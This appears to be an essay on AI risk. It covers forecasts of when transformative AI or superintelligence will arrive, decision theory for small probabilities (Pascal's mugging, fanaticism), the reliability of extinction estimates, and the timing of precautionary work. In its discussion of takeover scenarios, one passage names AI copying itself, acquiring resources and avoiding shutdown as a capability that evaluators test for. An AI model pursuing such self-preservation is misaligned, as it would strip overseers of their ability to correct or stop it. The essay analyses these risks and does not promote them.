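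Ord forecasts when transformative AI will arrive. He loosely defines it as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, close to the early end of his 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He puts the chance of it arriving within the next five years at roughly one in five.

These figures imply that, if transformative AI has not already arrived, its yearly chance of arriving averages about 4% over the first five years, then between 6% and 7% until 2038, and less than 2% after that. The late fall makes sense for much the same reason that Laplace's estimate shrinks with each failure. If companies spend enormous sums for another twelve years and still don't succeed, the problem is probably harder than it looked.

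### Averaging two forecasts

Ord suggests that averaging the forecasts of Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, is a reasonable option. In an invented example with two forecasters, Carla expects AGI early and Omar expects it late. The last column averages their probabilities, which treats them as equally likely to be right.

| Years from now | Carla's chance of arrival by then | Omar's | Average |
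|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| 3 | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| 5 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 15 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 30 | 98% | 50% | 74% |
| 50 | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 60 | 100% | 90% | 95% |

Carla's 80% interval is 2 to 15 years, and Omar's is 15 to 60. Averaging their two distributions gives an 80% interval of 3 to 50 years. Carla's forecast accounts for all of the average's 10% chance of arrival within three years, and Omar's for all of its 10% chance of a wait longer than fifty.

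Averaging their *dates* instead of their probabilities concentrates the probability on middle dates, a forecast neither of them believes. The early ends of the two intervals average 8.5 years, the medians 17.5 and the late ends 37.5. This gives only a 10% chance to the first eight and a half years, although the average of the probabilities already reaches 25% by year five. It also gives little chance to the long waits that Omar thinks quite likely. Averaging the probabilities keeps a substantial chance of both early and late dates.

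The weights need not be equal. A reader who trusts Carla three times as much as Omar would give a 37.5% chance to the first five years and a 5% chance to a wait of more than fifty. That 5% is half the chance with equal weights, and it falls to zero only if the reader gives Omar no weight.

### Arguments for a narrower range

Some people agree that the date is uncertain but think Ord has spread his forecast too widely. Those who expect superintelligence soon object mainly to the late dates. MIRI would not be surprised if it arrived in two or five years, but would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away. Tens of thousands of researchers and engineers are working on AI with tens of billions of dollars in funding, and MIRI expects them to look for new methods if the current ones stall. Yudkowsky guesses that they need at most two more innovations as significant as the transformer,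 the design behind today's language models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI resembling a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030.

MIRI's point about resources is a good reason to give the next two decades more probability than the rule of succession does, but a weaker reason to dismiss later dates. If innovations of that size come once a decade, two of them would take all of MIRI's twenty years, and Yudkowsky himself calls the number a guess.

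Others object to the early dates. In October 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, and possibly much longer. He ruled out the next year or two. Many researchers share his doubts about current methods. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52.4% of the 103 researchers polled by the news site Cybernews from 1 to 9 October 2026 said AGI required a fundamental breakthrough.

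The need for a breakthrough makes the date more uncertain, not reliably late. It could come next month, as unexpectedly as fission did.

Another objection, which is partly right, is that some of the disagreement Ord relies on comes from definitions. A person who expects AI to do most office work by 2032 and one who expects it to do every job by 2060 may not disagree. The AI Impacts surveys show how much wording can matter. But in 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil all answered the same question, about when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and their medians were still very different. Forethought reports that Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved later and Erdil's earlier, so at least some of the gap may be closing.

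A forecast can also be too broad. If Amodei is right, Ord gave about a one-in-five chance to something that was nearly certain. People with strong evidence for a narrow range of dates should use it. But confident people on both sides think they have such evidence, and they can't all be right.

### Median dates in late 2026

The newest forecasts use different definitions and conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that a panel gave between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047, but both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median chance of that was 80%. Someone who accepts both 80% and 2050 gives AGI only a 40%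 chance of arriving by 2050, so their unconditional median must be later.

At the early end, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 among participants in its earlier forecasting survey. These participants chose to take a survey about AI progress, and the project describes their timelines as fairly aggressive. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, had two relevant questions open in July 2026.

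| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Date of forecast | Median date | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | A system that passes set tests, including a conversation test | July 2026 | August 2028 | About 1,800 forecasters |
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2026 | 2030 | 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
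| AI Futures Project survey | AI better than humans at every cognitive task | Survey on 2025 progress | 2030 | Self-selected forecasters |
| Cybernews poll | AI that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks | October 2026 | About 2029–2031 | 103 researchers; 22.3% said it already exists |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | A system that passes harder tests, including a physical assembly task | July 2026 | October 2032 | About 1,900 forecasters |
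| Ord | Transformative AI | 2026 | 2038 | 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines better and cheaper at every task | December 2024 | 2042 | About 10% of those invited replied |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | 2047 | Assumes arrival before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | April–May 2026 | 2050 | Assumes arrival before 2100 |
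| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | December 2024 | 2098 | Same survey as for tasks |

The Cybernews date is an inference from the answers. Some respondents thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years, so the middle respondent falls in the three-to-five-year group.

Most of the early dates come from people who follow AI forecasting closely or from polls with easier definitions. It is hard to tell whether the first group is better informed or has attracted people who expect AI soon. The Cybernews date is early largely because a system can meet its definition while failing at many jobs. The AI Impacts definition also includes physical work, such as installing the wiring in a house, which Ord's doesn't require.

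These dates also mostly concern what AI will be *able* to do. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander separately estimates the delay between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and actually doing half of them. He expects a delay because companies have to adopt the technology and regulators may slow them down. He gives a 25% chance that the delay will be under three years and a 50% chance that it will be under ten.

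Superintelligence would come later than most of the milestones in the table, though perhaps not by much. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked how long it would take AI to become vastly better than humans at all professions once machines could do every task. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that it would take at most two years and a 60% chance that it would take at most thirty. In the Cybernews poll, 5.9% of the researchers thought superintelligence already existed and 12.7% thought it could take more than 25 years.

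## Can a small or unreliable probability justify action?

Someone can think that superintelligence is decades away and would probably do no harm, and still think disaster is possible. To decide whether such a small chance matters, many philosophers multiply it by the size of the possible loss. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) suppose that humanity has a 0.1% chance of surviving for the billion years that the Earth stays habitable, with ten billion people living in each century. Survival would mean 100,000 trillion future people, so the expected number is 100 trillion. They then suppose that £1 billion of grants could lower the chance of an AI catastrophe that ruins this future by 0.001 percentage points. The grants would save a billion lives in expectation. That is 10,000 lives per £10,000, compared with about four lives per £10,000 for the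 best health charities.

Nobody has measured what such grants achieve, but the conclusion hardly depends on the exact figure. If they did a thousand times less good than assumed, £10,000 would still save ten lives in expectation. If they did a million times less, an advocate could also count the people who might one day live around other stars, and the grants would come out ahead again. Many people find this alarming rather than persuasive, because it seems to imply that any chance of a vast enough loss, however tiny, should determine what everyone does.

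### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned it into a dialogue. The victim is Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that people should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite loss. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal refuses because he thinks there may be only a one-in-a-thousand chance of that. The mugger then offers two thousand times the contents, but Pascal thinks he is much less likely to keep so large a promise.

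The mugger then claims to have magic powers from the Seventh Dimension. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will use them as promised at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet holds ten livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in exchange. The expected return is 100 happy days, or 99 after subtracting the day Pascal gives up. Pascal can find no mistake in the calculation and hands over the wallet.

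Pascal could have repeated the objection he made when the mugger offered money, that larger promises are less believable. Baumann (2009) makes this reply in *Counting on numbers*. It works only if a promise ten times larger is at most a tenth as likely to come true. That is reasonable for money, since a man who has to beg for a wallet is unlikely to own 20,000 livres. It is less obvious for magic, because someone who could grant a quadrillion happy days could presumably grant ten quadrillion. Pascal could also reply that a stranger with magic powers might just as easily reward people who keep their wallets, which is Hansson's test of alternative effects again.

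Either reply seems to give Pascal enough reason to keep his wallet. But both work by changing the probabilities in this one case, and someone could make every such correction and still have a tiny chance of an enormous gain. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues the story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for errors in his expected-value calculations. Other philosophers have looked for a general rule under which Pascal should walk away.

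### Ignoring small probabilities

The simplest such rule is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in a letter in 1714, according to *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023). In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon set the threshold at one in 10,000. A healthy man of 56 had roughly that chance of dying within the next day and did not worry about it. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of the rule more recently.

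Buffon's own example shows the problem with treating small risks as zero. If the man treats each day's risk of death as zero, he has no reason to write a will on any particular day, yet his chance of dying within the year is 3.6%. Anyone could ignore a large risk this way by dividing it into small enough parts.

Outcomes can be divided as well as time. Beckstead and Thomas imagine an offer of a 50% chance of ten more years of happy life. Those years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, so a person who ignored each one would think the offer worthless. Similarly, someone could divide a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by year and cause into 2,000 possibilities, each with a probability of one in 20,000, and then ignore them all.

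To fix this, Beckstead and Thomas suggest lining up all the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the two extreme ends, except to break ties, rather than judging each outcome separately. The 2,000 catastrophes then take up 10% of the line at the bad end, so nearly all of them count. This solves the problem of slicing a risk into many unlikely outcomes, but Buffon's man can still ignore each day's danger when the day comes.

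The rule may also have less support than it seems to have. Wilkinson (*In defense of fanaticism*, 2020) points out that Smith's preferred version lowers the threshold to fit each gamble. This solves a puzzle about gambles with infinitely many outcomes. But when the number of outcomes is finite, the threshold lies below the probability of the least likely one, so the rule ignores none of them and would not protect Pascal.

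### Every way out has a cost

Beckstead and Thomas show that the difficulty does not come from one badly chosen rule. In their example, God gives a dying woman a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that has a 99.9% chance of working, and she accepts. He keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by only 0.1%. She dies that night, after 50,000 swaps have left her with a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than one chance in a billion trillion of working.

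She can respond in three ways. If she makes every swap, she is *reckless*, and will give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough one. If she refuses at some point, she is *timid*, since no increase in the reward, however large, would persuade her to accept that tiny drop in probability. If she insists that each ticket is better than the one before but that the last is not better than the first, her preferences are *non-transitive*, and she can't rank the tickets from best to worst.

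Beckstead and Thomas argue that refusing at some point has strange consequences, even though it sounds sensible. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of being switched on, and will save 1,000 people if it is. An engineer offers to change it so that it saves 10,000, except that one time in a hundred it will malfunction and save only 999. That is plainly an improvement. The next change raises the usual number to 100,000 and lowers the number saved in a malfunction to 998, which is another improvement. After a thousand changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid person may have to say that this is no better than the original 10% chance of saving 1,000, even though every change was an improvement.

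Timid people's decisions can also depend on things they cannot affect. The most natural reason to be timid is the belief that the value of good lives has an upper limit. But then the value of saving people today depends on how close the world already is to that limit, and so on how many happy lives there have been in distant galaxies. Wilkinson raises the same problem about ancient Egypt, since it would be odd if a government had to research life there before deciding whether to fund a risky vaccine.

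Wilkinson concludes that a tiny chance of a large enough benefit can be better than a smaller benefit that is certain. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on mosquito nets that will certainly prevent one death, or on research that has a minute chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. He thinks the research is better even if the chance is one in 10^100. He admits that this seems wrong to him intuitively, but he does not trust intuitions about small probabilities. Jurors, for example, were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was one in a hundred as when it was one in a million.

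This evidence supports him less than he suggests. If people judge small probabilities badly, their feeling that each of the devil's swaps is good is also suspect, and much of the case against timidity depends on such feelings. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel instead treats decision theory as a tool that breaks when values are huge, and thinks people can sometimes put it aside without being irrational. Most people seem to do this already. But they still need a way to tell when values are too large for the tool.

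### Does the objection fit superintelligence?

These problems matter much only if the chance of disaster is tiny. In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Even the lower figure is 38 trillion times the probability that Pascal gave to the mugger keeping his promise. Rabi told Fermi that a 10% chance was not remote if people might die of it, and this applies almost as well to 3%. A government that takes a 3% chance of extinction seriously is treating it as it treats floods and epidemics, and doesn't need to decide whether to act on probabilities as small as the mugger's.

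An individual's choice is different because it depends on how much one person can change the risk. In the example by Greaves and colleagues, £1 billion lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, so a donor who gives £10,000 has a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing the catastrophe. Most of the value of preventing it depends on the 0.1% chance that humanity then lasts a billion years. The chance that the gift secures this long future is therefore about one in ten trillion, and the donor will almost certainly achieve nothing.

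The donor's case for giving depends heavily on those future people. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, a one-in-ten-billion chance of saving everyone is worth 0.8 lives, while the health charities save four. An individual could make a larger difference under other assumptions. If a thousand researchers together lowered the risk by one percentage point, each would lower it by an average of one in 100,000, which is worth 80,000 lives among people alive today.

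A long shot of this kind still differs from a mugging, because its effects add up when many people take the same bet. On the same assumptions, a million donors giving £10,000 each would lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points. But if a million people gave their wallets to Bostrom's mugger, the chance that he would pay any of them would still be about one in 10 quadrillion, because he either has magic powers or he doesn't. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such dangers to voting, where one ballot almost never decides the result but the ballots together always do. If everyone followed a threshold rule, no voter would vote and no donor would give, which is the slicing problem again.

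The comparison with voting works only if the combined effort would achieve something, and it doesn't show that individuals must always act on expected value. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the philosopher Balfour has a mugger ask for a pint in a pub. The mugger doesn't need to claim magical powers, because almost anything a person does has some infinitesimal chance of affecting the whole future of humanity. A donor who gives to AI research because of a one-in-ten-trillion chance needs a reason to refuse the mugger. The best reason seems to be that nobody can tell whether buying the pint would help or harm the future, whereas there is at least an argument that the research would help.

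### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that the estimates are guesses, and that governments should not base policy on them whether they are large or small. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would act on it without seeing their evidence.

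Narayanan and Kapoor say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents. But no past event is much like losing control of a superintelligence. People have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think neither helps predict whether anyone will build such a machine or lose control of it.

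A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a theory. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small ones. They can work out how much rarer larger impacts are, and how large an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

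That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the published graph. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but hardly any changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record is little evidence that a forecaster can predict rare events, so people can't simply trust the forecasters with the best records. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. If the two answered different questions, someone would have to score about a hundred million predictions to be 95% confident that the better forecaster would come out ahead under a standard scoring rule. Roughly a hundred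 thousand would be enough if they answered the same questions, but that is still far more than anyone is likely to answer.

These are good reasons not to treat 3% as a measurement, but not reasons to think the true figure is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that it is lower, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. They also say that anyone who relies on these estimates should use the superforecasters' rather than the AI experts'. That advice looks weaker now, since the superforecasters in the same tournament underestimated AI's progress by more than the specialists did. Still, forecasters who misjudged how fast AI would improve could be right about whether it will kill everyone.

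Hickman (2024), who disclosed that she worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that putting probabilities on unique events is useful in general and can be useful for policy. A reader who commented on the essay made what seems a stronger point, that the uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, but that is also a prediction about an unprecedented situation, so by their own standards it needs more support than a guess.

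One answer is that the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. A government that bans companies from publishing their AI models restricts people who may reasonably reject the forecast behind the ban, and it owes them an explanation. This argument is persuasive about bans but much weaker against paying for research, which restricts nobody, although taxpayers may still want to know why they are paying.

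Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that are helpful on balance "even if the risk is negligible". In "AI as Normal Technology" they later argued for *resilience*, meaning preparations that limit the damage when something goes wrong. For example, a hospital that keeps offline copies of its records and can run for a week on paper will cope better with a cyberattack, whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign state or an AI. The hospital can justify these preparations without estimating the chance of superintelligence. But offline records would be little help against a machine that had taken control of the country. The commenter also suggested checking that the chosen policies would still be good if the risk were high, and resilience alone may not pass that check.

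### Finding the break-even point

A decision-maker who lacks a reliable estimate of the probability may only need to know whether it is high enough to make acting worthwhile.

Here is an invented example. A government is considering a $10 billion programme that would remove a hundredth of the risk that AI kills everyone. It values that loss at $8,000 trillion, which is a million dollars for each of the eight billion people now alive and nothing for anyone born later. A hundredth of $8,000 trillion is $80 trillion, so the expected benefit is $80 trillion multiplied by the risk. The programme breaks even when this equals its cost:

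$10 billion ÷ $80 trillion = 0.0125%, or one in 8,000

If the minister's advisers put the risk between 1% and 10%, she can approve the programme without waiting for them to agree on a figure, because the whole range is far above the break-even point of 0.0125%. If their range were 0.001% to 0.005%, she could reject the programme. A more precise estimate could change her decision only if the range included the break-even point, as 0.001% to 1% does. It would then be worth paying for better evidence.

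The median estimates in the 2022 tournament all fall on the same side of this line. A figure based on a remark by Narayanan and Kapoor also does, but only narrowly. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times more than they would call optimistic, which puts their own threshold at about 0.015%.

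When a range of estimates straddles the break-even point, averaging them may hide the disagreement. Suppose nine advisers say 0.001% and one says 10%. The average is about 1%, eighty times the break-even point, although nine of the ten think the programme is a waste of money. If the minister trusts all ten equally, expected value favours going ahead, but she would be relying entirely on one adviser's estimate and should first find out what that adviser knows. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, reached a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, but warned that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and preferred to show the whole spread.

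The weakest number in the example is the assumption that the programme removes a hundredth of the risk. The tournament did at least produce estimates of the risk itself, but the hundredth is pure assumption, and the answer is just as sensitive to it:

| Share of the risk removed | Risk needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0125% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.125% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.25% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12.5% |
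| 1 in 1,000,000 | Cannot break even |

If the programme removes one part in 10,000 of the risk, the break-even point falls between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%, so the decision depends on which group is right. If the programme increases the risk, for instance by helping a careless company build its machine sooner, no level of risk can justify it, and a higher risk makes it a bigger mistake.

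Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explained why this share is so hard to estimate. Astronomers can say how great the risk from asteroids would be if nobody acted, and then ask how much a deflection system would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their systems do what users want in order to sell them. Nobody can say how dangerous AI would be without any safety work, and a forecaster who says 3% may be assuming that the programme, or something like it, goes ahead.

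Breaking even is also a low standard, since the money could do good elsewhere. At four lives for £10,000, health charities would save about three million people with $10 billion, if they could spend it as effectively as smaller sums. For the programme to save as many people alive today in expectation, the risk would have to be about 4%.

### How much is the future worth?

Advocates usually answer that comparison by counting future generations. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that this adds less than they think, particularly if they also believe humanity is in great danger. He starts from a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, in which every century of human life is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction.

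Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% per century. If humanity survives this century, it can expect five centuries of life, counting this one. A project that removes a tenth of this century's risk lowers it by two percentage points, so its expected gain is 2% of five centuries, or a tenth of a century. If the risk is only 2% per century, surviving this one is worth fifty centuries, but removing a tenth of the risk lowers it by 0.2 points. The expected gain is 0.2% of fifty centuries, which is again a tenth of a century. When the risk is higher, the project is more likely to save humanity, but humanity is also more likely to die out soon afterwards, and the two effects cancel exactly.

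Ten years of life for the whole world is still a great deal. But this model removes the astronomical numbers from Greaves and colleagues' case. With ten billion people in each century and a constant 20% risk, their £1 billion of grants would save the equivalent of 500,000 lives in expectation instead of a billion. A £10,000 donation would then save five lives instead of 10,000, and five is about what the health charities would save. With a constant risk of 0.1%, the donation would save 1,000.

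Thorstad considers several ways to restore the larger numbers, including letting each century be more valuable than the last, and finds the *time of perils* view the most promising. On this view, the danger is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing, so helping humanity through the next century or two secures a very long future. In the later version of his paper, *High risk, low reward*, he again supposes that a project removes a tenth of this century's 20% risk. If the risk falls to 0.1% per century after two dangerous centuries, the project is worth sixteen centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the project is worth less than half a century, because humanity would be unlikely to survive to the end of it whatever anyone did now.

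He doubts that the danger will fall so far so soon. People might become wiser, but he finds the accounts of how this would happen vague. Richer societies might spend more on safety, but the new technologies that make them rich might also endanger them. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids, but a few colonists on Mars could hardly stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

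Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the time of perils, saying only that it raises questions too difficult for one paper. This is a large omission in a discussion of superintelligence. A machine capable of killing everyone might, if people kept it under control, prevent engineered plagues and nuclear wars for a very long time. The danger would then be high until someone built it safely and low afterwards, the pattern that makes early precautions most valuable. But this argument depends on a further guess about what such a machine would do, which leaves it open to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection.

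Thorstad also accepts that some precautions may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today, and his argument does little to weaken the case for them. The hypothetical $10 billion programme is one example, since its $8,000 trillion figure leaves out everyone not yet born.

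## When should work on a distant danger begin?

It can make sense to delay even a worthwhile precaution. The best-known argument for putting off work on superintelligence comes from Andrew Ng, who built AI systems at Google before joining the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview that the robotics site Robohub shared on 27 February 2015, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonise Mars within a few hundred years and start dying of pollution there, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". Ng also wrote up the argument in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, where he applied the comparison to superintelligence and added that nobody had even landed on Mars yet.

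Ng thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he did not know how to work on it productively. Either claim could be true without the other. Engineers who bury nuclear waste know roughly how to guard against harm thousands of years from now, while doctors in fourteenth-century Florence did not know what to do about the plague around them.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied to the claim that superintelligence is too distant to worry about in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a solution. The right time to start depends on both when the problem will occur and its *lead time*, the years of work needed to prepare a precaution.

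In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked colleagues when superintelligence would arrive, and Russell was among the 67.5% who chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that the respondents saw no threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that by this reasoning people should ignore climate change too.

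So Ng and Russell could have agreed on an arrival date and still disagreed about what to do. Suppose superintelligence will arrive in 2069. Ng can safely ignore it until 2064 if the precautions take five years, but if they take fifty, someone should have started in 2019. If it will arrive in 2300, even fifty years of work can wait until 2250.

The asteroid comparison makes Russell's case look easier than it is, because astronomers would know the date of the collision and roughly what to do. NASA has already tested the method by crashing a spacecraft into a small asteroid, which changed its orbital period by about 33 minutes, according to *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026). An early push also has longer to work. Changing an asteroid's speed by a centimetre a second moves it about 300 kilometres off course in a year and 3,000 in ten, ignoring the effect of its orbit. With AI, nobody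 knows the date or what the equivalent of the push would be.

Ng could also reply that nobody has seen this asteroid, but astronomers who only suspect that one might be coming can still usefully build telescopes. They would also be wise to keep some rockets, since *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* warns that a few years' notice doesn't help if the response takes decades to build, unless the capacity already exists.

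Russell proposed a different Mars analogy, in which people are already preparing to move the human race there without considering what anyone will breathe. This fits the situation better in one respect, because even the first settler would need air, while overpopulation would be a problem only once the planet was crowded. Ng's evidence has also weakened since 2015. He pointed out that translation programs had been trained on far more text than any human could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse. They now translate well, though they still need far more text than a person does.

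### How much of the dispute is about when?

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week debate that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 between eleven sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and eleven specialists who were worried about AI. Participants read background material, made forecasts and talked by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

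Hardly anyone converted. The main question was whether AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100, which meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. But their answers to other questions were much closer:

| Question | Median sceptic | Median worried participant |
|---|---|---|
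| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The worried group's figure is about 170 times the sceptics' on the question about 2100, but only a third higher over a thousand years. This might mean that the two groups agree about the danger and disagree only about when it will come.

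The two questions covered different outcomes, however. "Severe harm" included the death of half the population and a drop in average well-being below 4 out of 10, neither of which is necessarily an existential catastrophe. If the sceptics had spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would come before 2100, nearly twenty times the 0.12% they gave to existential catastrophe. So they must expect the danger to be greater in later centuries, or most of the harm to fall short of existential catastrophe, or both. One sceptic said his view would be substantially different "if we were talking about the 22nd, 23rd, or 24th century", which suggests that timing explains at least part of the gap.

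Both groups expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically important thinking within the century. The sceptics expected humans to stay in charge for hundreds of years after that, while the worried group expected humans to lose that position by 2045. The institute says in its summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, that it can't fully explain why the sceptics expected such a long interval. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need physical abilities, or that a long tail of tasks would still need people.

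When to start work depends partly on how much time will pass between the arrival of powerful AI and machines dominating the world. A method of testing whether a powerful AI follows instructions has to be ready when such AI arrives, so the time available to develop it is about the same however long that interval is. A plan for a world that machines already dominate could wait for centuries if the sceptics are right that the interval will be long.

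Few of the sceptics seem to have thought their low numbers were a reason to do nothing, and many found their own forecasts worryingly high. One said that to the sceptics "a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying. The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, and the worried half were recruited through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Their median forecasts therefore don't represent what experts in general think. But their answers show that people can differ enormously about the probability of disaster this century without differing much about whether anyone should prepare.

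### What to do early and what to leave until later

The asteroid comparison is less useful for answering Ng's other claim, that he did not know how to work on the problem productively. Toby Ord examined this claim in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), an essay in which he asked how the value of an hour's work changes with when someone does it. Four of his five factors favour starting early, and one favours waiting.

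Toby Ord uses the term **nearsightedness** for the way early work loses value because a distant problem is hard to see clearly. He imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then discover that AI was not the greatest danger, that she had worked on the wrong part of it, that ordinary AI researchers were going to solve her problem anyway, or that regulation would have achieved more. Ord says nobody could blame her for failing to foresee this, but she had left herself exposed to bad luck when she could have waited until she knew more.

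How much people learn by waiting depends on what they need to know. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the sceptics and the worried group closer together. The best question was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair from opposite groups, knowing the answer would on average narrow a 22.7-point gap by only 1.2 points. People may therefore have to wait a long time to learn whether the danger is real. They might learn much sooner what powerful AI systems look like inside and how they go wrong, which is what Ord's imaginary researcher most needed to know.

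**Course setting** means checking whether an effort is heading in the wrong direction and, if so, correcting it. A ship ten degrees off course at the start of a voyage should correct this at once, since every hour of delay takes it further from its route. Ord's example is a movement that trains specialists in one danger when it should train people who could work on several. He considered his own essay to be course setting.

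**Self-improvement** covers anything that makes a person or an organisation lastingly more capable. A student who intends to get a degree should do it at 20 rather than 60, to have forty more years to use it. Similarly, a charity that could learn to raise $1 million a year instead of $10,000 should do so as early as possible. Ord also counts making an organisation less likely to collapse as self-improvement.

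**Growth** turns an hour of work now into more hours later. Money in the stock market might double in two or three decades and buy twice as much labour. Ord thought recruiting could do far better. One early hour might produce a hundred later ones, until the movement had found most of the people who were easy to interest. He warned that a movement can lose its values or fall apart if it grows too fast.

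**Serial depth** is the number of stages that must be done one after another. Builders can't start on the tenth floor of a skyscraper until the ninth is built, however many builders there are. If solving the AI problem takes ten discoveries, each dependent on the last, a crash programme in the final year may fail even with unlimited money. Russell's argument from lead time relies heavily on this factor, but Ord was least sure of it. The examples he knew from business suggested starting only a couple of years early.

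He suggested that specific research on a distant danger could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much as the same work done later. If both guesses are right, the choice between the two makes a hundredfold difference. He therefore recommended spending the next decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving most of the specific research until afterwards.

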